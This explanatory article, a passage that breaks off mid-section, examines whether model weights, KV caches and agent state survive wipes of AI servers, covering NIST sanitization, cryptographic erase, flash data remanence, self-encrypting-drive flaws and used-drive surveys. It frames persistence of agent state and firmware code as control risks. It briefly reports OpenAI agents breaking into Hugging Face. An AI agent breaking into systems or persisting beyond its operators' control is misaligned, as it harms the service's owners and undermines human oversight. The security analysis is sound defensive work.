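# Whether model weights and agent state can survive routine wipes of machine-learning infrastructure

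## What does a routine wipe do, and what could survive it?

A routine wipe is any step an operator takes to return a machine to a clean state. Data centres that train and run AI models do this often, such as when a job ends, when technicians reinstall a faulty server, when a cloud company passes a rented machine to another customer, and when old equipment leaves the building. Each wipe clears some parts of the system and leaves others alone. What remains may include a copy of a model, the working notes of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a command line), or a program that will run again. Whether that is a problem depends on what remains and on which people or software will later read or run it.

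### An AI server and the services around it

The DGX B300, a server NVIDIA sells for both training and running models, has most of the parts relevant to a wipe. Two ordinary processors do the general work, with 2 TB of main memory. Eight accelerators, the chips that do AI's heavy arithmetic, each have 288 GB of their own memory, or 2.3 TB in total. Two 1.92 TB flash drives hold the operating system, and eight larger ones, about 31 TB in total, provide fast local storage for data in use. Network cards connect the accelerators to other servers, and two more connect the machine to the storage and management networks.

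The server also contains a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC). It has its own network port, through which an administrator can remotely view the screen, restart the server or install a new operating system. The BMC does not depend on the main system, so it still runs when the server cannot start because fewer than three power supplies are working.

Firmware is the software stored in a device's own chips, below the operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* has 21 entries, including the BMC, the accelerators, the network cards, both kinds of flash drive, several security chips and the power supplies. The files are small. For a related product, a switch that connects accelerators, NVIDIA lists the BMC's firmware at 65 MB and the code that starts the machine at 17 MB.

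AI servers, though, work alongside shared file storage, backups, package caches (local copies of the software libraries that servers install) and image registries, which hold ready-made copies of programs and whole systems. UMass Unity's *Using HuggingFace Datasets*, a guide for users of a university cluster, shows how to load a Llama model from a folder that the whole cluster shares, so that nobody needs a personal copy. If an administrator wiped every server that had used that folder, the model would still be in it.

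### What there is to survive

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and their total size is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Google's Gemma 4 31B, at two bytes per parameter, comes to 62.6 GB, which the experiments in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) fitted onto one 80 GB accelerator. Kimi K2 Thinking, a larger Chinese model with about half a byte per parameter, takes 554 GB, and *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) describes running it across eight accelerators. At the top end of the open models, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, released for download in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or roughly 1.4 TB at half a byte each and 5.6 TB at two bytes. The smaller version would fit in the accelerator memory of a single DGX B300. The larger version would exceed that memory but take up less than a fifth of the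 machine's data drives.

A model in service exists in several places at once. Its files sit on a drive or in shared storage. When the service starts, the software copies the weights through main memory into accelerator memory. The weights stay unchanged there while the service runs (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026, *CloakLM*). Companies also copy the files to many servers, often in data centres owned by others.

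Training also produces copies of the weights in checkpoints, which are saved snapshots that let a run resume after a failure. A checkpoint is far bigger than the model because it includes the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training method keeps for each parameter. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, puts the checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model at 105 GB, of which 90 GB is optimizer state, and that of a trillion-parameter model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. Its model of failure rates implies a checkpoint every 9.3 minutes on a cluster of 16,000 accelerators and every minute and a half on one of 100,000, which would mean writing over 14 petabytes a day. These targets come from one set of published failure data (Meta's, for Llama 3), so a given company may save less often. Still, a long training run writes the weights to storage many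 times. *Deep Dive Into Checkpointing* (2026), from the storage industry association SNIA, compares saving these snapshots to local drives, shared flash storage, and slower network disks. Saving to local drives takes one or two seconds but requires additional copies on other machines in case the host fails.

The KV cache is less familiar. To produce each new word a language model consults all the text before it, and to avoid repeating that work it keeps intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The size grows in a straight line with the text:

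bytes per token = layers × 2 × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

For Llama-3-70B, this gives 80 × 2 × 8 × 128 × 2, or 327,680 bytes per token. In *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, Singh (2026) calculates that a 128,000-token text therefore needs 42 GB, compared with 140 GB for the weights. Newer designs need much less. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates about 24 GiB for a million tokens in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, though two of the inputs are assumptions because Moonshot did not publish them.

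A KV cache often disappears with the job, but accelerator memory is scarce, and operators now move these caches elsewhere so they can reuse them when the same opening text comes up again. *Building py-kvcache* (Kanichai, De Matteis and Trivedi, 2026) surveys software that puts them in main memory, on local flash drives, on shared file systems and in remote object stores. A cache in any of the last three is a set of ordinary stored files, and it outlives the process that made it.

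Agent state is whatever an agent needs to carry on its work: notes, files, tools, logs and credentials. It takes up little space by comparison. A text of 128,000 tokens is perhaps half a megabyte as plain characters, about 80,000 times smaller than the KV cache that Llama-3-70B would build from it, and the plain text is usually enough to resume a task the next day. A credential is only a line of characters. Much of this state sits in the user's home directory, the folder for personal files and settings. For instance, Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* shows a login that writes the user's access token to a file there. (Hugging Face is the largest platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI agents broke into it in July 2026.) According to Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation*, files downloaded from the platform also go into the home directory by default, so that programs don't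 have to fetch them again.

### Five kinds of wipe

The smallest wipe is ending a process. The operating system stops the program and reclaims its main and accelerator memory, but leaves files in place.

Deleting a container goes one step further. A container gives a program its own set of files, separate from the rest of the machine. Deleting it also deletes the changes the program made inside it, but leaves the machine itself and any folders the operator had connected from outside the container.

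Reimaging replaces the operating system and its software with a stored copy, which takes between 15 minutes and an hour on NVIDIA's servers. According to NVIDIA's *Reimaging the System*, the process erases everything on the system drives, including home directories. The technician can choose from a menu whether to reformat the data drives or keep their contents. Persistent hardware settings do not change, and the installer updates the firmware of one family of network cards but no other system firmware.

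Handover means passing a machine, or part of one, to a new user. In 2019, the security company Eclypsium published a test of how IBM's SoftLayer cloud, which rented out whole physical servers, cleaned them at handover. Its researchers rented a server, changed a single bit in a comment inside the BMC's firmware, added an extra administrator account to the BMC, and returned the machine. They then rented servers from the same data centre until they got the same one back, which they identified by its serial number. The extra account was gone, but the altered firmware, the BMC's logs and its old root password were still there. The test covered one provider and one type of server, the firmware change was deliberately harmless, and IBM announced a response the day before publication, so the experiment is poor evidence about clouds in 2026. It does show that a working clean-up procedure can remove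 one thing from a component and miss another in the same component.

Decommissioning takes equipment out of service for resale, recycling or scrap. At this stage, operators use formal sanitization standards, which grade the treatment of storage as Clear, Purge or Destroy.

The table shows which parts each step usually affects, though local practice varies. "Yes" means that the step normally acts on that part, but the old contents may still be recoverable.

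| Part of the system | End a process | Delete a container | Reimage | Hand over a whole machine | Decommission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory that the program was using | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The container's own files | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System drives and home directories | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data drives | No | No | Optional | Usually | Yes |
| Firmware, including the BMC's | No | No | Mostly no | Varies | Varies |
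| Shared storage, backups, registries | No | No | No | No | No |

The order is less neat than the columns suggest. On a shared cluster, an accelerator may pass from one user's job to another's within seconds, without reinstallation. This handover reaches no further than ending a process does. The bottom row is the only one that no step reaches, and it covers the places where companies deliberately keep the copies they least want to lose.

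### Residue, persistent code and reintroduction

Something can outlast a wipe in three ways, and they call for different worries.

Residue is leftover data that does nothing until someone reads it. Examples include weights on a drive that a technician reformatted but never overwrote, and a conversation left in memory that the next user's program receives uncleared. Residue threatens secrecy, so it does no harm if nobody reads it, and the owner can remove the risk by destroying the medium or the decryption key. The harm also depends on how much data someone recovers. A tenth of a model's weights may be worth very little to a thief, but an access token is short enough to be recovered whole.

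Persistent code survives the wipe and runs again without anyone reinstalling it, which threatens the operator's control of the machine. Such code in the BMC is worse than a leftover file because, according to Eclypsium, the controller's job requires it to have access to the host's files and memory and to be able to send data over the network. The code can also undermine the security software running above it, so an operator who suspects an infection cannot simply rely on checks run on the machine itself. Firmware files of tens of megabytes have room for programs but not for the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, which are more than 8,000 times the size of the 65 MB example, so in practice the concern with firmware is surviving code rather than surviving weights.

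Reintroduction can happen even when nothing survives on the machine. Data or code returns from a place that the wipe did not cover, such as a backup, a shared folder, a registry image or another server. This too threatens control, since a machine that fetches and runs a compromised image is compromised again, even if its drives were fully erased. It is hard to detect by inspection because the machine can pass every check and load the old software a minute later. It can also happen without anyone intending it, because stored copies are kept for restoring servers.

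A threat to secrecy can become a threat to control. For example, a login token left on an old drive is residue that threatens secrecy until someone uses it, and then that person controls whatever the token gives access to.

### One agent, five wipes

Suppose a company has an agent that fixes bugs. It runs in a container on a server like the DGX B300 and writes its notes to a file inside that container. Its model, the 554 GB Kimi K2 Thinking, is stored in the Hugging Face cache in a home directory on the system drive. The company has mounted the cache folder in the container so that the agent doesn't have to download the model again. By default, Hugging Face keeps the login token under the same folder, so the token is available in the container too, possibly without anyone having intended it.

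When the company ends the process, the copy of the weights in accelerator memory is lost. The KV cache is lost too, unless the company has set up one of the external stores. All three files remain unchanged, so a restarted agent still has its notes, model and login.

Next the company deletes the container. The notes file is deleted with it, but any notes the agent had already saved elsewhere, such as in the company's code repository, survive. The model and the token also survive because they were stored outside the container and were only visible from it.

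Reimaging erases the home directory, which removes both the cached model and the token from the system drive. The model would survive if an administrator had moved the cache to the data drives and chosen the option that preserves them. NVIDIA recommends those drives for files that users want to keep through a reimage. Erasing the token file removes only one copy of the token, and any other copy would still work because the permission is held on Hugging Face's servers. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a token from a browser login expires after a while but renews itself as long as someone keeps using it.

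Then the company returns the server, and the provider hands it to a new customer. This agent never touched the firmware, so a gap like the one at SoftLayer makes no difference to it. Meanwhile, the company rents a replacement. A setup script downloads the model, restores the notes from last night's backup and fetches the token from the company's password store, and the agent is back at work within the hour. Nothing the agent could use survived on the old server. Its work continued entirely through reintroduction, which in this case is what its owner wanted.

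Years later, a recycler shreds the old server's drives, destroying any data left on them. The backup still holds the notes, and anyone can still download the model from Hugging Face. The token works until it expires or someone revokes it.

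## What do the sanitization standards promise?

The best-known rules for erasing storage come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body, which first published them in 2006 and released the current version in September 2025. That version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the target data (the sensitive data that the owner wants to eliminate) "infeasible for a given level of effort". Whether a drive counts as sanitized therefore depends on the adversary, because a wipe that stops a curious colleague may not stop a laboratory. The purpose is to keep others from reading the data, and the guide lists "ensuring confidentiality" among its keywords.

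### Clear, Purge and Destroy

NIST recognizes three methods, called Clear, Purge and Destroy. Clear usually means overwriting every location that a user can address through the drive's normal interface. It protects against someone who plugs in the drive and tries ordinary recovery software, according to *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, Connolly's guide for the erasure-software company Blancco. One pass is normally enough. An old US military manual led people to overwrite drives many times, in some cases 39, but NIST now advises anyone who wants more assurance to use Purge or Destroy instead. According to BitRaser, which also sells erasure software, a factory reset counts as Clear on devices that offer no way to rewrite their storage, such as many phones, even if it deletes only the pointers to the files.

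Reimaging a server may not reach even this level. If the installer rebuilds the file index and writes the new system over part of the drive, anyone can still read the old data on the rest of it through the normal interface.

Purge and Destroy both make recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques. Destroy also leaves the drive unable to store anything, while Purge may leave it usable. In the July 2025 public draft, which the final guide replaced two months later, Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an adversary such as a nation state has these techniques.

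People still destroy working drives, even though Purge and Destroy should defeat the same recovery effort, because destruction requires less trust. Purge works only if the manufacturer built the erase function correctly, which some manufacturers have not, while anyone can see that a drive has been reduced to ash. *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard, 2026) calls destruction the most certain method but also expensive and wasteful. It lists as an open question whether resistance to advanced laboratory techniques should remain the threshold for Purge.

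NIST prefers Purge to Clear whenever Purge is possible. One reason is that overwriting a flash drive can miss old data. The drive spreads its writes across many cells so that none wears out early, and it keeps spare capacity that the user cannot address. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical storage, but the user can address only 900 GB. Overwriting every address could leave old data in the other 124 GB, or 12% of the drive. KillDisk, which sells erasure software, acknowledges that overwriting from the server does not satisfy Purge on flash. The operator has to use the drive's own sanitize functions.

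Physical destruction has also become harder, because storage is now so dense that NIST advises against shredding or pulverizing anything above the lowest security categories. SNIA explains that a fragment of a disk platter two millimetres square can still hold a large amount of recoverable data. The industry standard IEEE 2883 is stricter and no longer approves either technique, which leaves melting and incineration. Degaussing, which wipes magnetic disks with a strong field, does not erase flash, although it may break the drive and so appear to have worked.

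### How cryptographic erase works

The fastest form of Purge leaves the data where they are and destroys the key that makes them readable. On a self-encrypting drive, it works like this:

1. The drive generates a random media encryption key and keeps it inside.
2. It encrypts all user data with that key before storing them. The user cannot turn this off.
3. It may also encrypt the key itself with another key, known as a key encryption key.
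4. When the operator sends the erase command, the drive overwrites the media key, or the key that protects it, with zeros, ones or random data. NIST's term for this is zeroization.
5. The encrypted data stay on the drive, but nobody has the means to decrypt them.

The effort needed to get the data back is then, in the draft's terms, that of the weakest part:

effort to recover = min(strength of the key, strength of the cipher and the way the drive uses it)

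If the drive destroys only the outer key, which encrypts the media key, that encryption has to be as strong as the encryption of the data. NIST asks for at least 128 bits of strength throughout, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying half of them would take about five trillion years. The erase usually takes a fraction of a second, whatever the size of the drive.

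Cryptographic erase works only if the data can't be read without the key, and NIST advises against using it where that is doubtful. For example, a drive may have held sensitive data before anyone turned encryption on. Destroying the key leaves that unencrypted data intact, so the draft rules out cryptographic erase as a Purge even if the operator doesn't know whether this happened.

Copies of the key are a more awkward problem for a large operator. A company may back up its keys, or deposit them with a central service, to avoid losing data when a server fails. Anyone who later obtains one of these copies, which may be only 32 bytes long, can read the "erased" drive. NIST doesn't forbid external key management, and the 2025 revision clarifies when it may be acceptable, but the operator then has to account for every copy. Software encryption raises a similar doubt because it often stores the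 key on the same drive, where other software can reach it. In the draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend adding another sanitization method in that case unless the organization is confident that it has protected the keys and destroyed every copy.

NIST also urges caution with data that will stay sensitive for a long time, because future computers, including quantum computers, might break today's encryption. This risk is probably smaller for model weights than for most secrets, since newer models tend to overtake them within a year or two, but customer records in an agent's logs could still be sensitive decades later.

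A newer concern is how much data one key protects. Most self-encrypting drives use XTS-AES encryption, whose standard used to allow almost unlimited data under a single key. Chandramouli and colleagues report that the 2025 revision recommends at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) per key and sets a hard limit of 256 TiB, because encrypting large amounts of data under one key makes the key easier to discover. Each data drive in a DGX B300 holds nearly 4 TB. If such a drive used one key for everything, it would exceed the recommendation but stay well within the limit.

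### From erasure recipes to a programme

The 2014 version of NIST's guide had tables of techniques for each kind of device, which were convenient but became outdated. Similar guidance from UTHSC, a health sciences university in Tennessee, lists the menus staff should open on a Samsung Galaxy S5 running Android 4.4.2.

NIST removed the tables in 2025. The guide still covers cryptographic erase in detail, but for other techniques it refers readers to IEEE 2883, specifications from the National Security Agency (NSA), or another standard that the organization has approved. Most of the guide is about how to run a sanitization programme. It says an organization should classify its data, set a minimum method for each class, decide who does the work, judge whether the results are adequate, and keep records. This suits an AI company with thousands of drives better than a set of technical instructions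 would, since most of its mistakes are likely to involve drives that nobody thought about. But a customer now learns less from a company's claim that it follows NIST 800-88, because two companies can both say so while using different techniques. The customer has to ask which technical standard the company follows.

The standard for data-centre drives will usually be IEEE 2883, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022. The international storage security standard, ISO/IEC 27040, also defers to it on specific techniques, according to SNIA (2024). For flash, the main contribution of IEEE 2883 is to base Purge on commands that the drive carries out internally. The drive can erase whole blocks of cells, including spare ones, or destroy its encryption key. On NVMe drives, the usual type in AI servers, the sanitize command covers every namespace (the separate volumes an operator can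 create on a drive), whereas overwriting one volume would leave the others untouched.

The makers of NVMe drives have a reason to support these functions properly, because both the NVMe specification and the Open Compute Project's specification for data-centre flash drives refer to IEEE 2883 for their Purge requirements. Erasure is less certain on drives with the older ATA interface. According to Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*, the IEEE standard treats Secure Erase, a long-established ATA command, as unreliable unless the manufacturer confirms how it works. A 2025 companion standard, IEEE 2883.1, helps organizations choose between the methods.

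### Verification and validation

The 2025 guide distinguishes verification from validation, which people often confuse. Verification means confirming that the operation completed. After a Purge command, a technician checks the tool's completion status, any errors, and the health of the drive. After destruction, someone inspects the remains. Validation means deciding whether the operation made the target data inaccessible.

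An operation can pass verification and fail validation. A program might overwrite a flash drive without error and still leave data in the spare capacity. The draft gives the example of a shredder that runs correctly but produces pieces 50% larger than the organization allows. Validation can also fail because part of the drive has stopped responding, or because the operator was untrained or used an unapproved tool. The organization then repeats the job with another technique or moves to a stronger method.

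Validation is a judgement about risk and doesn't usually involve searching the drive for leftover data. NIST does not require anyone to sample the contents after Clear or Purge unless the organization's own rules do. This is reasonable, because reading a flash drive through its normal interface covers only the addressable space, where data are least likely to have survived. After a cryptographic erase, reading the drive can show that the old files no longer decrypt, but not that every copy of the key is gone. Horizon Technology warns that adding a Clear technique to a cryptographic erase can impede verification, presumably because the new data replace what the technician would have checked. An operator who wants both should check the cryptographic erase before overwriting anything.

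The result still depends heavily on the manufacturer. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft included a model statement for vendors to publish about their drives. If the hypothetical drive in that statement finds a defect in a location where it stores a key, it tries to rewrite the location, continues, and reports success if everything else worked. A technician who checked only the completion status would not learn about the defect. In January 2026, four months after NIST published their final guide, Chandramouli and Hibbard were on a webinar panel whose slides still listed "What constitutes 'proof' of sanitization?" as an open question.

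### One server, two new owners

Suppose a company owns a server like the DGX B300, with its ten flash drives. A research team has used it to train an unreleased model, and the company rates the weights as highly sensitive. The server is now going to another team.

NIST advises Purge for drives that will stay inside the organization, whether the sensitivity of their data is low, moderate or high. Although Clear would be acceptable for low-sensitivity data, the technician should purge all ten drives because any of them may hold checkpoints, caches or login tokens. Cryptographic erase is enough if the drives have encrypted everything from the start and no other copy of the keys exists. Otherwise the technician can use block erase. A drive that no longer responds to commands must be destroyed.

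Drives that aren't properly sanitized can leak data even when the server stays in the building. In Blancco's 2026 survey, over 30% of enterprises reported a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed drives or devices that still held data. Blancco sells data-erasure software, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Three years later the company retires the server. If the drives hold highly sensitive data, NIST advises Destroy, which in practice means melting or incineration. An ordinary recycling firm's shredder is not enough. If the second team kept only low- or moderate-sensitivity data on the drives, the company could purge them again and sell them. Whether the first team's weights should still count toward the drives' sensitivity is a matter of judgement. The company accepted the remaining risk when it validated the earlier Purge, but at that point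 the drives were staying on its premises.

SNIA, by contrast, would generally reserve destruction for drives on which other methods, or their verification, have failed. On that view, the company could purge and sell even the drives that had held the unreleased weights. This seems sensible for most corporate data, because destruction wastes good hardware, but ten used drives are worth so little compared with the weights of a leading model that destroying the drives is the better choice.

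Each drive gets its own certificate at each step. For one data drive that needs destruction at the end, the two might read as follows:

| Certificate field | Passing to another team | Leaving the company |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, model, serial number | Identifies the drive | The same entries |
| Media type and source | Flash, from the research server | Flash, from the second team's server |
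| Method | Purge | Destroy |
| Technique | Cryptographic erase | Incineration |
| Tool | Erasure software and its version | The furnace used |
| Verification | Completion status, errors, drive health | Inspection of the remains |
| People responsible for verification and validation | Names, positions, contact details, date, place, signatures | The same details for the new check |

These certificates describe drives and do not establish that a model is gone. The draft lets an organization note where backups are but does not require it. The certificates also don't account for drives that never received one. For example, a technician might have returned a data drive that failed in its first year to the manufacturer under warranty, possibly with part of a checkpoint on it. The company would notice the gap only if it had recorded every drive on arrival and compared that list with the certificates.

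### Memory, cloud storage and firmware

Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft explicitly assumes that the organization can correctly identify where its information is. They add that an organization that can't do this will probably lose control of some media holding sensitive data. Locating the information is easy for a single laptop, but it may be the hardest part of sanitization for an AI company with weights and checkpoints on many servers.

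The guide's definition of storage media includes volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. However, the draft advises most organizations to concentrate on storage that keeps its contents when the power is off. That advice makes sense for a server being sent to a recycler, but it is little help with a shared accelerator, which stays powered between jobs.

The 2025 revision also explicitly covers cloud storage. A customer cannot physically destroy a cloud provider's drive, which may hold other customers' data, and BitRaser describes cryptographic erase as the only viable method for such storage. If the provider encrypts each customer's data under a separate key, it can destroy one customer's key without affecting the others' data. The customer has to trust that no data was stored outside the encrypted area and that no copy of the key remains. A dedicated IEEE standard for cloud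 and virtual storage was still in development in January 2026, so the guide covers more here than the detailed technical rules that support it.

The guide suits firmware least well. It counts read-only memory and flash chips as storage media, so it covers a chip that holds firmware as a place where secrets might remain. But its methods make data unreadable, which doesn't address persistent code. An operator needs a BMC chip to have working firmware, and needs evidence that the code is the manufacturer's. Separate standards on firmware integrity cover that. The problem also affects drives, because a drive's own firmware carries out the sanitize command and reports success.

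Even if IBM had purged every drive in the SoftLayer server that Eclypsium tested, and issued a correct certificate for each, the next customer would still have received the altered BMC firmware.

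## Can weights be recovered from drives after they are erased?

Weights can rarely be recovered from a drive after someone has run a working erase function over all of it. Most recorded recoveries come from drives that nobody erased or whose owners only deleted the files. Relying on deletion is especially risky with flash storage, because a drive can hold old versions of a file that the operating system cannot access and that overwriting the file may not remove.

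### Why flash drives keep old copies

A flash drive writes data in small units, called pages, but can erase only in large ones, called blocks. In drives from around 2010, a page was typically 4 KB and a block had 64 to 256 pages. Writing can only turn ones into zeros, and turning them back requires erasing the whole block. Changing one page in place would therefore mean copying every other page in the block elsewhere, erasing the block and writing everything back.

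To avoid this, the drive's controller (a small processor running the drive's own firmware) writes the new data to an empty page when a program overwrites part of a file. It then updates an internal map so that the old address leads to the new page. The old page drops out of the map but keeps its contents until the controller erases its block. Before erasing the block, the controller moves any pages still in use, which can create more copies.

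In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues saved 1,000 small files to a drive, took it apart and read the chips directly. They found up to 16 stale copies of some files. The drives they studied had 6% to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity. On one of the 3.84 TB data drives in a DGX B300, that would be 230 to 960 GB of extra flash, enough for several copies of a mid-sized model.

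An operating system can use a command called TRIM to tell a drive which addresses a deleted file occupied, which lets the controller clear the old pages early. *Static Forensic Analysis of File Carving on SSDs* (Dahlan, Yudhana and Yuliansyah, 2026) notes that recovery succeeds less often from flash than from magnetic disks, and TRIM is probably one reason. But the controller decides when to clear the pages, and Wei and colleagues warned that TRIM had no reliable effect on security.

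### The erase tests of 2011

Wei and colleagues tested whether erasure techniques designed for magnetic disks worked on flash drives. They filled drives with a recognizable pattern, applied an erasure technique, dismantled the drives and measured how much of the pattern remained on the chips. Their reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they thought a simpler version would cost $200, so an adversary would not have needed the resources of a national laboratory to read data that an overwrite had missed.

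The researchers first tested the drives' built-in erase commands. Of 12 drives, eight supported the standard command of the time. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not tell whether the erase had worked. The command worked reliably on only four of the other seven. Two had a bug that made it fail unless the drive had recently been reset, though they reported the failure. The last drive reported success but erased nothing, and its file system still opened normally.

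Overwriting the whole drive worked better than the spare capacity would suggest. Two passes were usually enough on drives that didn't encrypt their data, but on one drive about 1 GB (1% of the data) remained after 20 passes. A single pass in random order could take up to 121 hours. Degaussing left the data intact on all seven chips tested.

Erasing single files while leaving the rest of the drive intact worked worst. The researchers tried more than a dozen overwriting methods, most of them from government standards, on 1 GB files. Some methods left as little as 0.01% of a file in their best run, but every method left at least 4% in its worst run, and one left about 75%. Overwriting the drive's free space 100 times left 79% to 87% of the deleted data on the one internal drive they tested this way.

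That last group of tests matters most for a machine that stays in service. If a team deletes an old checkpoint from a server and runs a file-shredding program, the program overwrites the file's addresses, but the controller sends the new data to other pages, so some of the checkpoint may remain. Wei and colleagues proposed changing the controller to blank stale pages by turning their remaining 1 bits into 0s. This caused no errors on chips that store one bit per cell, but on chips with two bits per cell it always corrupted one other page. Some of the two-bit chips developed further errors after a few dozen uses or fewer. Flash has become denser since then, so the method is probably less practical now.

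These figures are out of date. None of the 12 drives supported the newer command that erases every block, including the spare ones, because its standard was still a draft. But the mechanism has not changed, and SNIA's *Is the Data Really Gone?* still treats simple overwriting as unsuitable for flash, partly because it wears out the drive.

### Flaws in self-encrypting drives

Encryption should make stale copies harmless, because they can't be read without the key. In *Self-encrypting deception* (2019), Meijer and van Gastel examined how well drives protected that key. They analysed the firmware of nine models made between 2014 and 2018 by Crucial, Samsung and Sandisk, which together supplied roughly 60% of the market at the time. They assumed that an attacker had a locked, powered-off drive but not its password.

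They rated five of the nine models as compromised, one as probably compromised, and one as probably safe. For the other two, the result depended on how the owner had set up the encryption.

The most common kind of flaw was that the encryption key didn't depend on the password, as it does in a well-designed drive. On several of these models, the firmware compared what the user typed with a stored value and, if they matched, unlocked the data with a key that the drive already had. Anyone who could make the firmware skip the comparison could read everything, however strong the encryption was.

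Remapping can also leave old copies of a drive's encryption key. The controller may write each new version of the key to a fresh page, as it does with other data. If a drive first stores its key unprotected and then replaces it with a password-protected version, the unprotected one may survive. Meijer and van Gastel found this weakness in Samsung's 840 EVO. Samsung told them that later models kept the key material at a fixed physical location.

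The password flaws don't prevent cryptographic erase, because a drive that actually destroys its key is unreadable even if it checked passwords badly. They matter when a drive leaves without being erased, for example because it was stolen or went back to the manufacturer after failing. The stale-key flaw is more worrying for erasing weights, because cryptographic erase works only if no copy of the key survives.

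The owners could not easily have discovered any of this. The compliance tests of the time checked whether a drive responded correctly to commands, and a drive with a useless password check would pass them. Microsoft's BitLocker made the problem worse because, by default, it turned off its own encryption when a drive offered hardware encryption. Microsoft later changed the default in a preview of Windows. Meijer and van Gastel recommended adding software encryption, preferably open-source and audited, rather than relying on the drive alone.

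All nine drives were consumer or office models, so it would be a mistake to apply this study's failure rate to data-centre drives. In a 2019 response published by CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, Seagate said its enterprise drives had certified protection against these threats, but this is a manufacturer's assurance about its own products.

### What is known about current data-centre drives

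There is little public evidence on current drives. Nobody appears to have published a 2025 or 2026 equivalent of Wei and colleagues' San Diego experiment. For that, independent researchers would need to buy data-centre drives from several manufacturers, run the modern sanitize command and read the chips. The nearest positive result comes from an older test of an office drive, the Micron 1100. Micron paid the recovery company Kroll Ontrack to check the drive, and reported that the sanitize function removed all user and system data.

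There is some evidence of defects in data-centre drives. In October 2024, CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2024-47973* (2024), an entry in a public database of security flaws, described a defect in the spare capacity of some Solidigm data-centre drives, including the D7-P5520, that could disclose information to an attacker. A related entry in the US government's database, NVD's *CVE-2024-47976*, covers a firmware flaw in how some of the company's drives remove access, which could let someone who physically has the drive gain access. Under the published severity rating, that attack is difficult but its effect on confidentiality is high. Neither entry establishes that data survived a sanitize command, but they show that firmware mistakes in the relevant parts of a drive did not end with the consumer models of the 2010s. Solidigm's *Security Center* lists the firmware versions that fix each flaw and recommends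 that customers always install the latest.

The erase commands have improved. NVM Express, the group that maintains the NVMe specification, explains in *How do you securely erase data on an NVMe SSD?* that the sanitize command also removes metadata and information waiting in the drive's queues. If the drive resets partway through, it resumes erasing automatically, so a power cut shouldn't leave a half-erased drive that someone mistakes for a clean one.

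Checking that an erase worked has also become somewhat easier. After a block erase or a cryptographic erase, a drive's error-correction data no longer match its contents, so attempts to read it fail. SNIA's *Storage Sanitization Recent Evolution* (2024) describes an addition to NVMe that allows reads despite the mismatch. After a successful sanitize, the drive enters a state in which it returns whatever is on the flash, so that a technician can look for the old data.

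Geldman and Hatfield, of the manufacturers Kioxia and Seagate, point out that an audit cannot cover spare capacity and retired storage, because they are not accessible through the drive's interface. These are the areas that caused the original problem. The drive's own firmware also answers the read requests, so a company worried about a firmware bug is relying on that same firmware to reveal it.

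Wei and colleagues concluded that each implementation should be tested individually before it is trusted. This is more practical for an AI company than for a person with one laptop, because the company may own thousands of identical drives. It could fill two or three of them with a known pattern, sanitize them and pay a laboratory to read the chips. The result would apply only to that model and firmware version, but it would be better evidence than the drive's report that the erase finished.

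### What people find on used drives

Surveys of second-hand drives instead measure whether sellers erase them at all. Researchers at the University of Hertfordshire examined 200 used hard disks, half from the United States and half from Britain, and found previous owners' data on 59%, according to Comparitech, which commissioned the work. Dark Reading's *Sensitive Data Lingers on Used Storage Drives Sold Online* (2019) reports that Blancco and the recovery company Ontrack surveyed 159 drives and found sensitive data on about four in ten. All the sellers had insisted that they had properly sanitized the drives, according to Silicon UK's *Second Hand Drives On eBay Still Hold Personal Data*.

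Many of those sellers may have believed their drives were empty. TechRadar's *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs* reports that researchers at Abertay University bought 100 used storage devices, mostly USB sticks, and 98 of them looked empty. Only 32 were clean. The researchers recovered some files from 26 and every file from the other 42.

These figures need some discounting because several of the sponsors sell erasure or recovery services, most online sellers are not data-centre operators, and many of the samples were magnetic disks, which behave differently from flash. But it is not clear that companies are much better at erasing their drives. *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices* (Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work that included disks from corporate servers, and reports recoverable data on around 60% of them, including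 confidential documents, databases and cryptocurrency keys.

They also asked whether buyers look for old data, which the other surveys did not. Of 46 people who had bought used storage on a Swiss platform, almost a third had not checked for old data, 70% had formatted the device, and none had used forensic tools. The sample is small and includes only people willing to answer a survey. The results are fairly reassuring for someone selling a drive that held holiday photos, but they are little evidence about a drive from a leading AI company, which someone might buy precisely because of where it came from.

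### Morgan Stanley's data centres

The best-documented corporate failure began in 2016, when Morgan Stanley closed two data centres, in Poughkeepsie, New York, and Columbus, Ohio. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described it in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Morgan Stanley Smith Barney LLC* (2022). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Morgan Stanley hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data. Under the plan, a specialist subcontractor would wipe the equipment, record each device in a database that Morgan Stanley could check, and issue certificates for whatever it destroyed. Early in the project, the movers stopped using the specialist and began selling devices to another firm, which wrongly believed they had already been wiped. The movers handled about 4,900 devices. Many could not store data, but 53 were storage arrays, which together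 contained roughly 1,000 drives.

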